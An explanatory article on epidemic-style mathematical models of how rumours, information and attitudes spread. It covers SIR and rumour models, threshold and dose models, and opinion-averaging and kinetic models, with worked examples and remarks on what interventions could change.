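# Epidemic models of opinion spread and the use of optimised interventions to steer public attitudes

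## Epidemic models and why they were applied to ideas

Epidemic models of opinion spread are equations, adapted from the study of infectious disease, that describe how ideas, rumours and attitudes pass between people. An attitude, or opinion, is how far a person favours or opposes something, and modellers usually write it as a number from 0 to 1 or from -1 to 1. Researchers use the models to explain why one idea took hold and another faded. Some also set a goal, such as lowering support for a view by a certain date, and use an algorithm to search for the messages, timing and recipients that come closest to achieving it. Health authorities use disease models in much the same way to plan vaccination programmes.

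The comparison between ideas and infections is older than the epidemic equations. *Propagation of opinions on a network* (2026), a mathematical paper on rumours, traces it to the social psychologists Tarde and Baldwin in the late nineteenth century. Kermack and McKendrick published the equations in a 1927 paper on disease, and almost forty years passed before anyone seriously applied them to ideas.

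### Compartments and mixing

A compartment is a group of people that the model treats as alike. The simplest scheme has two compartments, susceptible (able to catch the disease) and infected (able to pass it on). A third compartment, recovered, can be added for people who have had the disease and can neither catch it again nor transmit it. The model tracks only the share of the population in each compartment, written s, i and r, and these shares always add up to 1.

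The model also needs a rule for who meets whom. Modellers usually assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Meetings between susceptible and infected people are then proportional to s multiplied by i. Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026) point out in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* that if either group doubles, new infections double too. Real towns don't mix this way, but modellers still use the assumption because it lets them work with a couple of numbers instead of a map of every acquaintance, and because it allows exact answers.

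For a disease that leaves no immunity, people go back to being susceptible when they recover. This is the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible):

ds/dt = −βsi + γi

di/dt = βsi − γi

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two shares change. The spreading rate β (beta) is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if every contact were susceptible. Only a share s of contacts are, so each infected person causes βs new cases a day, and together they infect a share βsi of the population each day. The recovery rate γ (gamma) is the fraction of infected people who recover each day, so a share γi of the population recovers daily. If γ is 0.1, an infection lasts ten days on average. Both terms appear in both equations with opposite signs because people only move between the two compartments.

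Where recovery brings lasting immunity, the outflow goes to the third compartment instead. That gives the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered):

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

### The threshold at 1

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. In both models it equals the spreading rate divided by the recovery rate, β/γ. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1 per day, an infected person infects on average 0.3 people a day for ten days, so R0 is 3. R0 does not measure how fast an epidemic spreads, since doubling both β and γ leaves it unchanged but makes the epidemic run twice as fast.

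Taking γi outside a bracket turns the equation for the infected share into

di/dt = γi(R0·s − 1)

Since γi is positive whenever anyone is infected, infections rise when the bracket is positive and fall when it is negative. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the bracket is close to R0 − 1. Infections therefore grow if R0 is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

Above the threshold, infections in the SIS model grow until s has dropped to 1/R0, where the bracket is zero. The infected share of the population then stays at 1 − 1/R0, which is half when R0 is 2, though individuals keep becoming infected and recovering. In the SIR model nobody returns to the susceptible compartment, so infections peak as s passes 1/R0 and then fall to zero. A modeller who chooses between the two is therefore assuming either that the thing being modelled will persist or that it will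 die out.

These equations describe averages, but a small outbreak can die out by chance. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024) calculate the probabilities in *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*. When one person is infected and R0 is 2, the next event is a new infection with probability 2/3 and a recovery with probability 1/3. An outbreak that starts from one person therefore dies out with probability 1/R0, here 1/2. If it starts from ten people, the probability is (1/2)^10, less than one in a thousand. When the model is applied to ideas, a single message that failed to spread is therefore poor evidence that R0 was below 1.

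### Who is never infected

An SIR epidemic ends before it has reached everybody. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, stress the reason: it stops for lack of infected people, while some susceptible ones remain. How many remain follows from a short calculation. Dividing the second SIR equation by the first removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s)

Integrating this shows that the quantity i + s − ln(s)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. At the beginning i is almost 0 and s almost 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the value is 1. At the end i is 0 again. Setting s − ln(s)/R0 equal to 1 and rearranging gives the final-size equation, in which s is now the share of people who never caught the disease:

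ln(s) = −R0(1 − s)

One solution is always s = 1, which means no epidemic happens. When R0 is above 1, there is a second solution, and *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* proves that it is less than 1/R0.

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the same equation from a simple probability argument. Suppose a share 1 − s of the population ends up infected, and each infected person makes R0 transmissions on average, including those to people already infected. That averages R0(1 − s) transmissions per person in the population. If transmissions land independently, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−R0(1 − s)), which must equal s, the share never infected. The derivation doesn't use the timing or duration of infections, so the final size depends on R0 alone.

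When R0 = 2, the equation becomes s = e^(−2(1 − s)), which can be solved by repeated substitution. A first guess of s = 0, meaning that everyone is infected, gives 0.135. Putting 0.135 back in gives 0.177, and further substitutions give 0.193, 0.199 and 0.202, until the value settles at 0.203. So 20.3% of people never catch the disease and 79.7% do.

An outbreak cannot start if enough people are already immune. If a share p is immune, the susceptible share s begins at 1 − p, and infections cannot grow as long as R0(1 − p) is no more than 1. The smallest such p is 1 − 1/R0, the herd-immunity share, which is 50% for an R0 of 2.

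When half the population has caught the disease, the SIR equations put about 15% of people in the infected compartment. They each go on to infect fewer than one other person on average, but these later infections add another 29.7% of the population, bringing the total to 79.7%. Epidemiologists call this addition overshoot. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, proved that overshoot can never exceed 29.84% of the population, a maximum reached at an R0 of about 2.15, so the 29.7% here is close to the limit. They also compared the theory with the first COVID-19 wave in the Brazilian city of Manaus, where the model predicted an overshoot of about 29% and antibody data gave 30%. The match is less impressive than it looks because they had to choose the date on which the wave ended and assume that the virus spread almost unchecked.

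*On COVID-19 Modelling* concludes that the herd-immunity threshold is useful as a test before an outbreak but not once one is under way. For a campaign against an idea, the model would imply that making half the audience resistant beforehand achieves far more than letting half catch the idea and recover.

### Four things that can spread

To apply an epidemic model to ideas, a modeller must first decide what counts as being infected. A laboratory can test for a virus, but Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues (2025) observe in *One pathogen does not an epidemic make*, their review of contagion research, that there are no "cultural pathogens" to identify and culture. At least four different things can take the pathogen's place: information, shared content, attitudes and behaviour.

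When someone hears a claim that a vaccine is dangerous, information has spread. If they forward a post about it, perhaps to mock it, content has spread. If they come to distrust the vaccine, their attitude has changed, and if they skip the appointment, their behaviour has changed. Each can happen without the next. Many people who have heard the claim don't believe it, and some who distrust the vaccine still get it because an employer requires it.

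The four also behave differently in the equations. People seldom become unaware of a claim once they have heard it, so the recovery rate for information is close to zero. In a model with no recovery, everyone in a well-mixed population is eventually informed. But a person may forward a post for only an afternoon. Attitudes can weaken or strengthen by degrees. A yes-or-no compartment cannot represent this, so later models give each person a degree of infection.

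The infection term βsi may be wrong as well. It assumes that each exposure adds the same risk wherever it comes from, a pattern known as simple contagion. In complex contagion, exposure to several sources has more effect than repeated exposure to one. As an example, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues say that ten friends who each recommend an article once are more persuasive than one friend who recommends it ten times.

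Most of the available data concern shared content, because platforms record it. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues describe re-share counts as only a first, simple proxy for social contagion, and they doubt that a single piece of information could turn anyone against vaccines. The cause of a share is also hard to establish. Someone may pass on a meme because many friends liked it or because they had already shared a related one, and the record can look the same either way.

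Their account of Samoa shows several of these layers at once. Two children died after nurses prepared a vaccine with an expired muscle relaxant instead of water. Anti-vaccine sentiment spread, and first-dose coverage for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from over 75% in 2017 to about 40% in 2018. A measles outbreak in 2019 killed more than 80 children. The coverage figures measure behaviour, so they don't show how many parents heard the news, how many changed their minds about vaccines in general, or how many stayed away for a while.

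Mathematicians often have good reason to blur the distinction. *Asymptotic behavior for a general class of spreading models* (2025) puts rumours, opinions, information and misinformation under the label "rumour". This does no harm in proofs about the long-run behaviour of a class of equations, but it matters once someone fits the equations to data and draws conclusions. An R0 estimated from shares describes how sharing spreads. Using it to predict how many people will change their attitudes or actions requires separate evidence that links sharing to those changes.

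### The 1964 proposal and the reply

Probability theorists had studied rumours before the 1960s. The textbook *Epidemic Modelling* dates the earliest work to Rapoport and co-workers, starting in 1948. In 1964, Goffman and Newill made the explicit case for treating ideas as infections in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, a four-page article in *Nature*. Goffman was a mathematician at Western Reserve University in Cleveland who worked on searching large document collections, and Newill was a colleague from its medical school.

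*Remembering William Goffman* (Harmon, 2008), a tribute by a former doctoral student, describes how Goffman and Newill applied the parts of an epidemic to the spread of ideas. People who hold an idea are infectives, those who might take it up are susceptibles, and those who drop out of the process are removals. A book or journal article is a vector, like the mosquito in malaria. Some people are immune and reject the idea, and a few pass it on without adopting it, as the cook known as Typhoid Mary spread typhoid without falling ill. Goffman and Newill then wrote differential equations for large populations and sketched a version with chance events for small ones.

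Their main example was psychoanalysis, in a passage that Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues quote at length. Freud was a host, and his writings carried the infectious material. Jung, who broke with him, represented acquired resistance, and the doctors of Vienna represented innate immunity. They thought the analogy also held for Darwin and evolution, Newton and mechanics, and the founders of religions. The vocabulary works well but is a little too easy to apply, because calling Jung resistant describes what he did and gives no way to predict which of Freud's readers would break with him.

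Goffman and Newill noted that people generally welcome epidemics of ideas but not epidemics of disease. This difference affects the equations. *The power of a good idea*, a later study that fits epidemic models to the spread of a scientific idea, points out that people avoid the sick but tend to seek out contact with a useful idea, and that the recovered compartment may have no real counterpart. In a test of the approach published in 1966, Goffman used a bibliography of research on mast cells, a type of immune cell, from 1877 to 1963. He counted authors as infected when they published about the cells and as removed a year after their last such paper. Output was sparse until the Second World War and then grew like an epidemic. Goffman tracked a behaviour, publishing, and did not measure whether the authors agreed with one another.

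Daley and Kendall replied in the same volume of *Nature* with *Epidemics and Rumours* (1964). They had been studying rumours with the tools of mathematical epidemiology, and they agreed that the tools apply. But they objected that a rumour model can take several forms, depending on the mechanism assumed for the growth and decay of the rumour, and that even the qualitative results "need not necessarily be as expected" from the analogy with epidemics.

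In the SIR model, infected people recover at a constant rate γ, whatever the people around them do. In Daley and Kendall's model, people stop telling a rumour when they find that their listeners already know it. *Propagation of opinions on a network* identifies this choice to stop as the strong difference from standard disease models, in which nobody can decide to stop being infectious. The threshold at 1 came from dividing a spreading rate by a constant recovery rate. If the rate at which people stop depends on how many others already know the rumour, the threshold can't be calculated this way, and whether a rumour has one at all must be worked out from the new model.

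## How rumour models stop spreading

The model Daley and Kendall published in full in 1965 sorts people into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who are telling it; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. These classes match the susceptible, infected and recovered compartments of an epidemic model, and a rumour passes from spreader to ignorant much as an infection would. But spreaders stop only when they meet someone who already knows the rumour, whereas infected people in an epidemic model recover with time.

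### Meetings and calls

In Daley and Kendall's version, people meet in pairs, and both can change. When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader, and when a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler. When two spreaders meet, each finds out that the other already knows the rumour, and both become stiflers. Meetings without a spreader change nothing.

Maki and Thompson simplified this in a 1973 book, and much of the later work uses their version. Contacts have a direction, like telephone calls. A spreader who calls an ignorant turns that person into a spreader, and a spreader who calls anyone else becomes a stifler. If the person called is also a spreader, that person keeps spreading.

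In a large population the two versions give the same averages. Calls between spreaders are twice as frequent as meetings, because either spreader can call the other, but each call turns one person into a stifler instead of two. Rada, Coletti and colleagues (2020) note in *The Role of Multiple Repetitions on the Size of a Rumor* that both versions lead to the same equations.

Let x be the share of ignorants and y the share of spreaders, and measure time so that each spreader makes one contact per unit. Let a be the chance that a failed telling, meaning a contact with someone who already knows, makes the spreader stop. The original models have a = 1. Then

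dx/dt = −xy

dy/dt = xy − ay(1 − x)

The term xy works like infection in the SIR model. The last term replaces recovery. Everyone who is not ignorant knows the rumour, so spreaders contact people who know it at the rate y(1 − x), and a fraction a of those contacts turn a spreader into a stifler.

### Who never hears the rumour

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, as it did for the SIR model:

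dy/dx = −(1 + a) + a/x

At the start x is almost 1 and y almost 0. Integrating from there gives the share of spreaders for any remaining share of ignorants:

y = (1 + a)(1 − x) + a ln(x)

The rumour is over when y returns to 0, which happens when

ln(x) = −(1 + 1/a)(1 − x)

This is the final-size equation of an SIR epidemic with R0 = 1 + 1/a. When a is 1, R0 is 2, so 20.3% of people never hear the rumour, the same share already calculated for people who escape a disease with that R0.

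Maki and Thompson estimated that 23.8% of people never hear the rumour. Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Santos (2026) report in *On Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Rumor Models* that Sudbury later corrected this by proving that the share approaches 20.3% as the population grows. Chance has little effect on the result in a town of 10,000, where the variance that Rada and colleagues quote implies a typical deviation of about half a percentage point.

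The figure of about 0.2032 is the share of the population that never hears the rumour, though Ben-Ari and colleagues at one point give it as the share that knows the rumour. *Propagation of opinions on a network* contains a similar error in one line, which gives the formula for people who never adopt an opinion as the share who do.

Small changes in the rules also change the share of people who never hear the rumour. In an essay about his mistake, Hayes described trying to simulate the Daley-Kendall model but using directed calls and letting both spreaders stop when one called the other. His program left about 28.5% of people ignorant. Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *Limit Theorems for a General Stochastic Rumour Model*, showed that this is the correct figure for the model he had actually programmed.

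### How many people spread it at once

The share of spreaders peaks where dy/dx is zero, at x = a/(1 + a). Substituting this into the formula for y gives a peak of 1 − a ln(1 + 1/a). For a = 1, the peak is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7% of the population, and it comes when half the population has heard the rumour.

That calculation uses the averaged equations. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025) proved in *The Maximum Proportion of Spreaders in Stochastic Rumor Models* that the peak proportion of spreaders in the random model, where people meet by chance, converges to the calculated value as the population grows. Earlier theorems mostly dealt with how a rumour ends.

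The peak share of spreaders is exactly twice the 15.3% infected at the peak of an SIR epidemic with R0 = 2. At any given x, y is (1 + a) times the infected share in the matching epidemic. A rumour can therefore reach as many people in the end as a disease does, but with far more people active at its peak.

| Chance of stopping after a failed telling (a) | Matching R0 | Never hear the rumour | Peak share spreading |
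|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.0% | 45.1% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.25% | 64.2% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.002% | 76.0% |

Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *On the behaviour of a rumour process with random stifling*, calculated the share of people who never hear the rumour in a broader model, where each spreader quits after a random number of failed tellings. The share depends only on the average of that number. Spreaders who always quit after their second failure leave 6.0% ignorant, as do spreaders who quit with probability one half after each failure, because both average two failures. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (2020) showed that this share falls exponentially with the number of failures people tolerate, by a factor of about 2.7 per extra failure once nearly everyone hears the rumour.

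### Why there is no threshold

Since a is a probability, the matching R0, 1 + 1/a, is always at least 2. This is well above the threshold of 1, so a rumour always spreads. Even if a were a ratio of two rates and could be any positive number, 1 + 1/a would still be above 1.

The equation for the spreaders shows why. It can be rewritten as

dy/dt = y((1 + a)x − a)

When x is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever a is. *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks* (Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues, 2008) explains that stifling depends on spreaders meeting people who already know the rumour. There are hardly any at the start, so the rumour is already widespread by the time stifling has an effect.

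Raising a is therefore a poor way to suppress a rumour. Even if a campaign raised it from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, by persuading everyone to drop the story the first time they tell it to someone who has already heard it, the share of people who hear the rumour would fall only from 94% to about 80%. The peak share spreading it at once would fall from 45% to 31%, which might help if the worry is a panic.

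The absence of a threshold also means that almost no rumour in the Maki-Thompson model dies out early. By contrast, an SIR epidemic that starts from one case with R0 = 2 dies out by chance half the time. In the rumour model, a lone spreader's first call always succeeds because nobody else knows the rumour, and in a town of 10,000 the chance that the next call fails is about one in 10,000. Much ordinary gossip does die out early, and the model probably fails to reproduce this because it assumes that nobody gets bored, forgets or moves on to another topic.

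### What else a planner could change

Getting people to talk less has little effect in these models. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez include a probability that a spreader tells the rumour at each contact. In the Maki-Thompson model, lowering this probability slows the rumour but does not change how many people hear it, because it cuts successful and failed tellings by the same proportion. In the Daley-Kendall model with a = 1, it also lowers the peak, because when two spreaders meet, either may bring up the story and so reveal that it is old. The peak never falls below 21.3%.

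It helps much more if people decline to pass the rumour on at all. In Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez's model with uninterested hearers, each ignorant who hears the rumour becomes a spreader with probability q and otherwise falls silent at once. The corresponding R0 is 1 + q/a. With a = 1, the rumour reaches 58% of people if half of hearers pass it on, and about 18% if a tenth do. R0 stays above 1 for any positive q, so there is still no threshold, but this guarantees only that the rumour reaches some fixed share of the population, which can be small.

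Prior knowledge can stop a rumour from taking off. In the rewritten equation, spreaders increase only while x is above a/(1 + a), so with a = 1 a rumour cannot take off if half the population already knows it and has finished telling it. With a = 0.1 the required share is 91%. This is self-defeating as a way to keep people from hearing the rumour, unless a warning or correction can make them treat it as old news without spreading it first.

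A threshold appears once people can lose interest on their own, a possibility that Daley and Kendall had raised. Nekovee and colleagues added a constant rate of forgetting, d, alongside stifling. If everyone else is ignorant, a spreader tells 1/d people on average before losing interest, and the rumour spreads only if that number is above 1. This is the SIR threshold, and it does not depend on a. Above the threshold, a still affects the final size, whose equation now has (1 + a)/(a + d) in place of R0. With a = 1 and d = 0.5, about 45% of people hear the rumour, compared with 80% when nobody forgets.

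In this version, the share of hearers who refuse to pass the story on can decide whether the rumour spreads. If spreaders would tell two people on average before losing interest, and fewer than half of hearers pass the story on, each spreader produces fewer than one new spreader on average and the rumour dies. *The Maki–Thompson Model with Spontaneous Stifling on Symmetric Networks* (Garcia, Luiz and Machado, 2025) drops the assumption of a constant forgetting rate and lets the time until a spreader loses interest follow any probability distribution.

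### When people have only a few contacts

The argument against a threshold relies on a well-mixed population, in which an early spreader almost never meets anyone who already knows the rumour. In a real circle of friends, every new spreader has at least one contact who knows it, the person who told them. *Control strategies and virality detection using early warning signals in rumor models* (2025) reports that researchers long believed the Maki-Thompson model had no threshold. *From subcritical behavior to elusive transitions in rumor models* (2021) showed that it does have one, which the standard averaged equations miss.

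A result in *Extinction, Survival and Fluctuations for the Spatial Maki–Thompson Model on Infinite Graphs* (Lacerda de Araújo, Machado and colleagues, 2026) makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose nobody has more than three contacts, and a spreader tells each contact who hasn't heard the rumour at the same rate as each contact who has heard it makes them stop. A new spreader has at least one contact who has heard it and at most two who haven't, so the chance of telling somebody before stopping is at most 2/3. After that, at most one contact hasn't heard it, and the chance of telling them is at most 1/3. The average number told is therefore at most 2/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 8/9, which is below 1, so the rumour is certain to die out.

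If spreaders stop half as readily, the same calculation gives 1.2 and extinction is no longer guaranteed. So in a sparse network, making people tire sooner can stop a rumour, contrary to the well-mixed result. The network's shape also matters. Lacerda de Araújo and colleagues proved that on networks that stretch out like a line, a rumour dies out no matter how weak the stifling is. On a two-dimensional grid, it has a chance of spreading for ever if stifling is weak enough compared with telling.

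*Propagation of opinions on a network* reaches a different conclusion because each point in its network is a whole, well-mixed community. In this model, the opinion always spreads if people judge whether it is old news only by their own community. When people also took account of more distant communities, as they might through the media, simulations on a ring of communities produced separate "bubbles" where the opinion took hold, with little adoption between them. The simulations covered only one mechanism, and others could also produce bubbles.

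### Listeners who need to hear it several times

In the basic models, an ignorant becomes a spreader after hearing the rumour once. Rada and colleagues instead required people to hear it a fixed number of times, k, before spreading it. With k = 2, 11.7% of people never hear the rumour, 25.1% hear it once and never pass it on, and the remaining 63% become spreaders. With k = 3, only 6.8% never hear it, but the share who become spreaders falls to about half.

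A more reluctant audience leaves fewer people uninformed because of the stopping rule. Telling the story to someone who has heard it but isn't yet spreading it does not count as a failure, so spreaders stay active for longer and reach more people. If spreaders gave up after meeting unresponsive listeners, the result could well reverse.

Coletti, Luiz and Rada (2025), in *The Maki-Thompson model with random awareness*, calculated that the share of people spreading the rumour at once peaks at 17.4% if people must hear it twice before spreading it (k = 2) and 11.1% if they must hear it three times (k = 3), compared with 30.7% if once is enough. They then let the required number vary from person to person. In one example, 5.3% of people never spread the rumour, 2.7% need to hear it once or twice, 16.3% three times and 75.7% four times. The rumour rises, subsides and then returns in a larger wave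 with no push from outside, so a second surge in a real rumour is not enough to show that somebody relaunched it.

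## Attitudes as a degree of infection

The rumour models that require several hearings already have states between ignorant and spreader, because two listeners may have heard the story a different number of times. Intermediate states matter even more for attitudes, because someone can go from mild doubts about a vaccine to strong ones without switching from "for" to "against".

A model without the middle ground gives odd results. Goetz, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling opinion dynamics and epidemiology*, start from a population with two opinions, such as wearing a mask and not wearing one. If it takes two people of the other opinion to convert someone, the share x that holds the first opinion changes according to

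dx/dt = px(1 − x)(2x − 1)

where p sets the speed of switching. The last factor is positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below, so a population split 51 to 49 ends up unanimous. When they add a disease, they assume that everyone who catches it switches opinion, since the old one gave no protection. One infection therefore turns a complete non-wearer into a committed wearer.

Pinasco, Saintier and colleagues (2026), in *Kinetic SIS opinion-driven models with asymmetric awareness feedback*, accept that vaccination status sorts people into classes, but argue that willingness to follow protective measures is a continuous trait that shifts with social influence and experience. Modellers have made the variable continuous in several ways, and the choice strongly affects their predictions.

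### Exposure that adds up to a threshold

Hochreiter and Waldhauser (2013) present the model closest to an epidemic in *Zombie Politics*. They wanted to study how to counter radical political views and hostile comments about companies, and they used an invented virus that turns people into zombies to keep real politics out of the paper. Everyone has a degree of infection between 0 and 1. A person who passes 0.75 becomes a zombie, who represents a convinced advocate, and only zombies influence others. When a zombie meets someone below the threshold, that person's degree of infection rises with a certain probability, called the virulence.

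The model treats everyone as infected to some degree, on the grounds that traces of even radical views are common. Only convinced xenophobes preach xenophobia, but few people can honestly say they have no reservations about the unknown. With traces this common, nobody could identify the first xenophobe, so the model has no patient zero.

The simulated society is a well-mixed population of 50 people. Five start as spreaders, with degrees between 0.8 and 1, and the other 45 start between 0 and 0.35. The mean infection level, or average degree of infection, starts at 0.25. (Hochreiter and Waldhauser call it the "mean infection rate", though it does not count new cases.) Without treatment, the last non-spreader disappeared after 160 days on average when the virulence was 0.3, and after 71 days when it was 1. They report mean infection levels of 0.59 and 0.81 for these runs. The 0.59 can't be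 the final level, because by then everyone is above 0.75. It is probably an average over the whole run.

They do not say how large the rise from one meeting was, but it was probably small. In a yes-or-no model with one meeting a day and certain transmission, the number of spreaders would grow from 5 to 49 in about six days. The run lasted 71 days, so either meetings were much rarer than that or each one added only a little.

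In an invented example, a person starts at 0.30 and each contact with a spreader adds 0.05. The person reaches 0.75 after nine contacts and begins to spread the view. A yes-or-no model would show no change for the first eight contacts and a new infection at the ninth. If only three meetings in ten have any effect, reaching 0.75 takes thirty meetings on average. A neighbour who started at 0.05 would need fourteen effective contacts.

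The mean infection level alone does not determine what happens next. If all 50 people had an infection level of 0.25, the mean would be the same as in Hochreiter and Waldhauser's starting population, but nothing would spread because nobody would be above the threshold.

### Why they leave out recovery

In a disease model, the recovered compartment can also include people removed by quarantine or death. Hochreiter and Waldhauser argue that a democracy has no equivalent, because it does not imprison people for their opinions and political opinions rarely kill those who hold them. They allow one possible exception, the denazification laws of Austria and Germany, under which some prominent advocates have gone to prison.

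This argument covers removal by force or death, but not people who have considered a view and rejected it for good, whom Goffman and Newill counted as immune, or people who lose interest. Leaving them out largely determines the result. If only treatment can lower a person's degree of infection, then without treatment it can only rise, and every untreated run with spreaders in it ends with everybody spreading. Hochreiter and Waldhauser say their untreated runs demonstrate that bad views spread without bound if unchecked, but their assumptions guarantee this outcome.

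### Exposure that people forget

Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal Behavior in a Generalized Model of Contagion*, had already built a model in which exposure adds up but also fades. At each time step, every person meets one other person at random. Anyone who meets an infected person receives a dose with probability p, and doses can differ in size. People remember the doses of the last T steps. They become infected when the remembered total reaches their individual threshold, and they can recover only after it has fallen below that threshold.

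Forgetting can change the outcome of the invented case above. Suppose the person at 0.30 meets a spreader every ten days. If contacts never fade, the ninth arrives on day 90 and the person becomes a spreader. If each contact counts for only 60 days, no more than six count at any time, so the level never rises above 0.60. With a meeting every five days, the ninth contact comes on day 45, before any earlier one has faded, and the person still becomes a spreader. Halving the number of contacts would therefore only delay conversion in Hochreiter and Waldhauser's model, but it can prevent conversion when contacts fade.

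This model includes older ones as special cases. If one dose is enough to infect anyone, it reduces to the SIR model. If every contact with an infected person delivers a dose and people need several, it becomes a threshold model, which is a form of complex contagion.

Dodds and Watts solved a version in which people recover as soon as their remembered total dose falls below their threshold and are then susceptible again. For a given memory length T, the type of outcome depends only on P1, the probability that one dose infects a person, and P2, the probability that two doses do.

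- If P1 is at least half of P2, the second dose adds no more than the first. A small outbreak grows when p is above 1/(T × P1) and dies out otherwise, much as in an ordinary epidemic.
- If P1 is less than half of P2 but at least 1/T, a contagion can also take hold below that value of p, provided that enough people are infected at the start. In one example, with p at 0.445, a contagion that began with 17.4% of people infected died out, and one that began with 17.5% went on to infect 90%.
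- If P1 is below 1/T, a small outbreak always dies out, and a contagion needs a large initial group whatever the value of p.

Small changes in susceptibility can therefore matter a lot. If people remember ten steps, 1/T is 10%, so a campaign that cut the share of people convinced by a single dose from 12% to 8% would move the population into the last group, where no small outbreak can grow. Dodds and Watts conclude that the most easily influenced people may matter more to a contagion than exceptionally influential ones.

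### Averaging other people's views

In a separate line of models, nobody is infected. People hold opinions on a scale and repeatedly replace them with a weighted average of their own and other people's. DeGroot proposed the standard version in 1974. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, write the rule as

x_i(t + 1) = a_i1 x_1(t) + a_i2 x_2(t) + … + a_in x_n(t)

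Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and a_i1, a_i2 and so on are the weights that person i gives to each of the n people, including himself or herself. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Anna starts at 0.2 and gives her own view a weight of 0.75 and Ben's a weight of 0.25. Ben starts at 0.8 and weights both views equally. After one round Anna is at 0.35 and Ben at 0.5. After two rounds they are at about 0.39 and 0.43, and they end up agreeing on 0.4. The result is closer to Anna's starting view because she gives Ben's view less weight than he gives hers.

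Hegselmann and Krause show that larger groups also reach agreement exactly when, after enough rounds, any two people both give some weight, directly or through others, to the same person. This condition is easy to meet, which became a problem for the field. In 1964 Abelson noted that almost all such models end in universal agreement and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that researchers actually found.

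In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people stay partly attached to their initial opinions. In one example, four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Positions can also harden over time. Hegselmann and Krause consider someone who listens to a person with a fixed opinion but gives that person less weight each round. If the weight shrinks as 1/t, the listener still converges to the fixed opinion, but if it shrinks as 1/t², the listener moves only halfway there.

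### Listening only to similar views

Another answer to Abelson is bounded confidence, the assumption that people are influenced only by opinions within a set distance of their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, each person moves in every round to the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε (epsilon), including their own:

x_i(t + 1) = the average of x_j(t) over everyone with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

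Each run started with 625 people at random points between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. With ε at 0.15 the population split into two camps, and at 0.25 it reached consensus. All three runs settled within 15 rounds.

Six people who start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with ε at 0.2, split into two camps. Each one listens to the nearest neighbours. The people at the ends hear others on one side only and move inwards, while the two in the middle at first stay put. As the outer people close in, they pull the middle two apart. After five rounds the third person is at 0.38 and the fourth at 0.62, too far apart to influence each other, and one round later everyone is at either 0.33 or 0.67. Hegselmann and Krause proved that such a split is permanent. They also report that five people at the same spacing would reach consensus, so the outcome can depend on the size of the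 group.

In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000), people meet in random pairs instead of all updating at once. If their opinions differ by less than the threshold, both move towards each other, and otherwise neither moves. Two people at 0.3 and 0.5 might both go to 0.4. Because both people in a pair move by the same amount, the population's average opinion never changes. High thresholds lead the population to converge on an average opinion, while low ones produce several clusters.

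In Hegselmann and Krause's version, the average opinion can move. When they let people listen to opinions further from their own in one direction than in the other, for example up to 0.25 above but only 0.10 below, the final opinions shifted towards the favoured side. A campaign that made people slightly more willing to listen to one side could therefore shift a population's opinions without changing any argument.

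### Distributions of opinion

For a large population, it is easier to follow the distribution of opinions than each person. Toscani (2006), in *Kinetic models of opinion formation*, borrowed the method from the physics of gases, where colliding molecules change each other's speed. Opinions run from −1 to 1. When a person with opinion w meets one with opinion v, the first person's new opinion is

w' = w + cP(w)(v − w) + D(w)η

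The middle term represents compromise, in which the person moves part of the way towards v. The constant c is less than one half, and P(w) is a number between 0 and 1 that can be smaller for people near the extremes, who are harder to move. The last term is a random change, η, that averages zero and represents what people pick up elsewhere, for instance from the web. D(w) sets how open a person at w is to this change.

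If P is 1 for everyone, the average opinion stays constant. If extreme people move less, they pull the average towards themselves. Suppose two people hold opinions of 0 and 0.9, with c at 0.25 and P(w) equal to 1 − |w|. The first moves to 0.225 and the second only to 0.878, so their average rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Without the random term, however, a meeting cannot produce an opinion more extreme than both starting opinions.

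Toscani then considered a very large number of meetings, each with a very small effect. With P equal to 1, the density g(w), which gives the share of people near each opinion w, follows what physicists call a Fokker-Planck equation:

∂g/∂t = (λ/2) ∂²(D²g)/∂w² + ∂((w − m)g)/∂w

The left-hand side is how fast the share of people with opinions near w changes. The last term represents compromise, which moves everyone towards the average opinion m, faster the further away they are. The term with λ (lambda) spreads people out through random changes, and λ measures how strong these changes are compared with compromise.

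The balance between the two terms determines the final distribution of opinions. If D(w) = √(1 − w²) and the average opinion is 0, the final density is proportional to (1 − w²)^(1/λ − 1). Opinions concentrate near the middle when λ is below 1, are spread evenly when λ equals 1, and pile up at both extremes when λ is above 1. Toscani mentions only the last pattern for this choice of D, though the formula gives all three. Chance influences can therefore polarise a population even if its average opinion never changes.

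### Opinions inside a real epidemic

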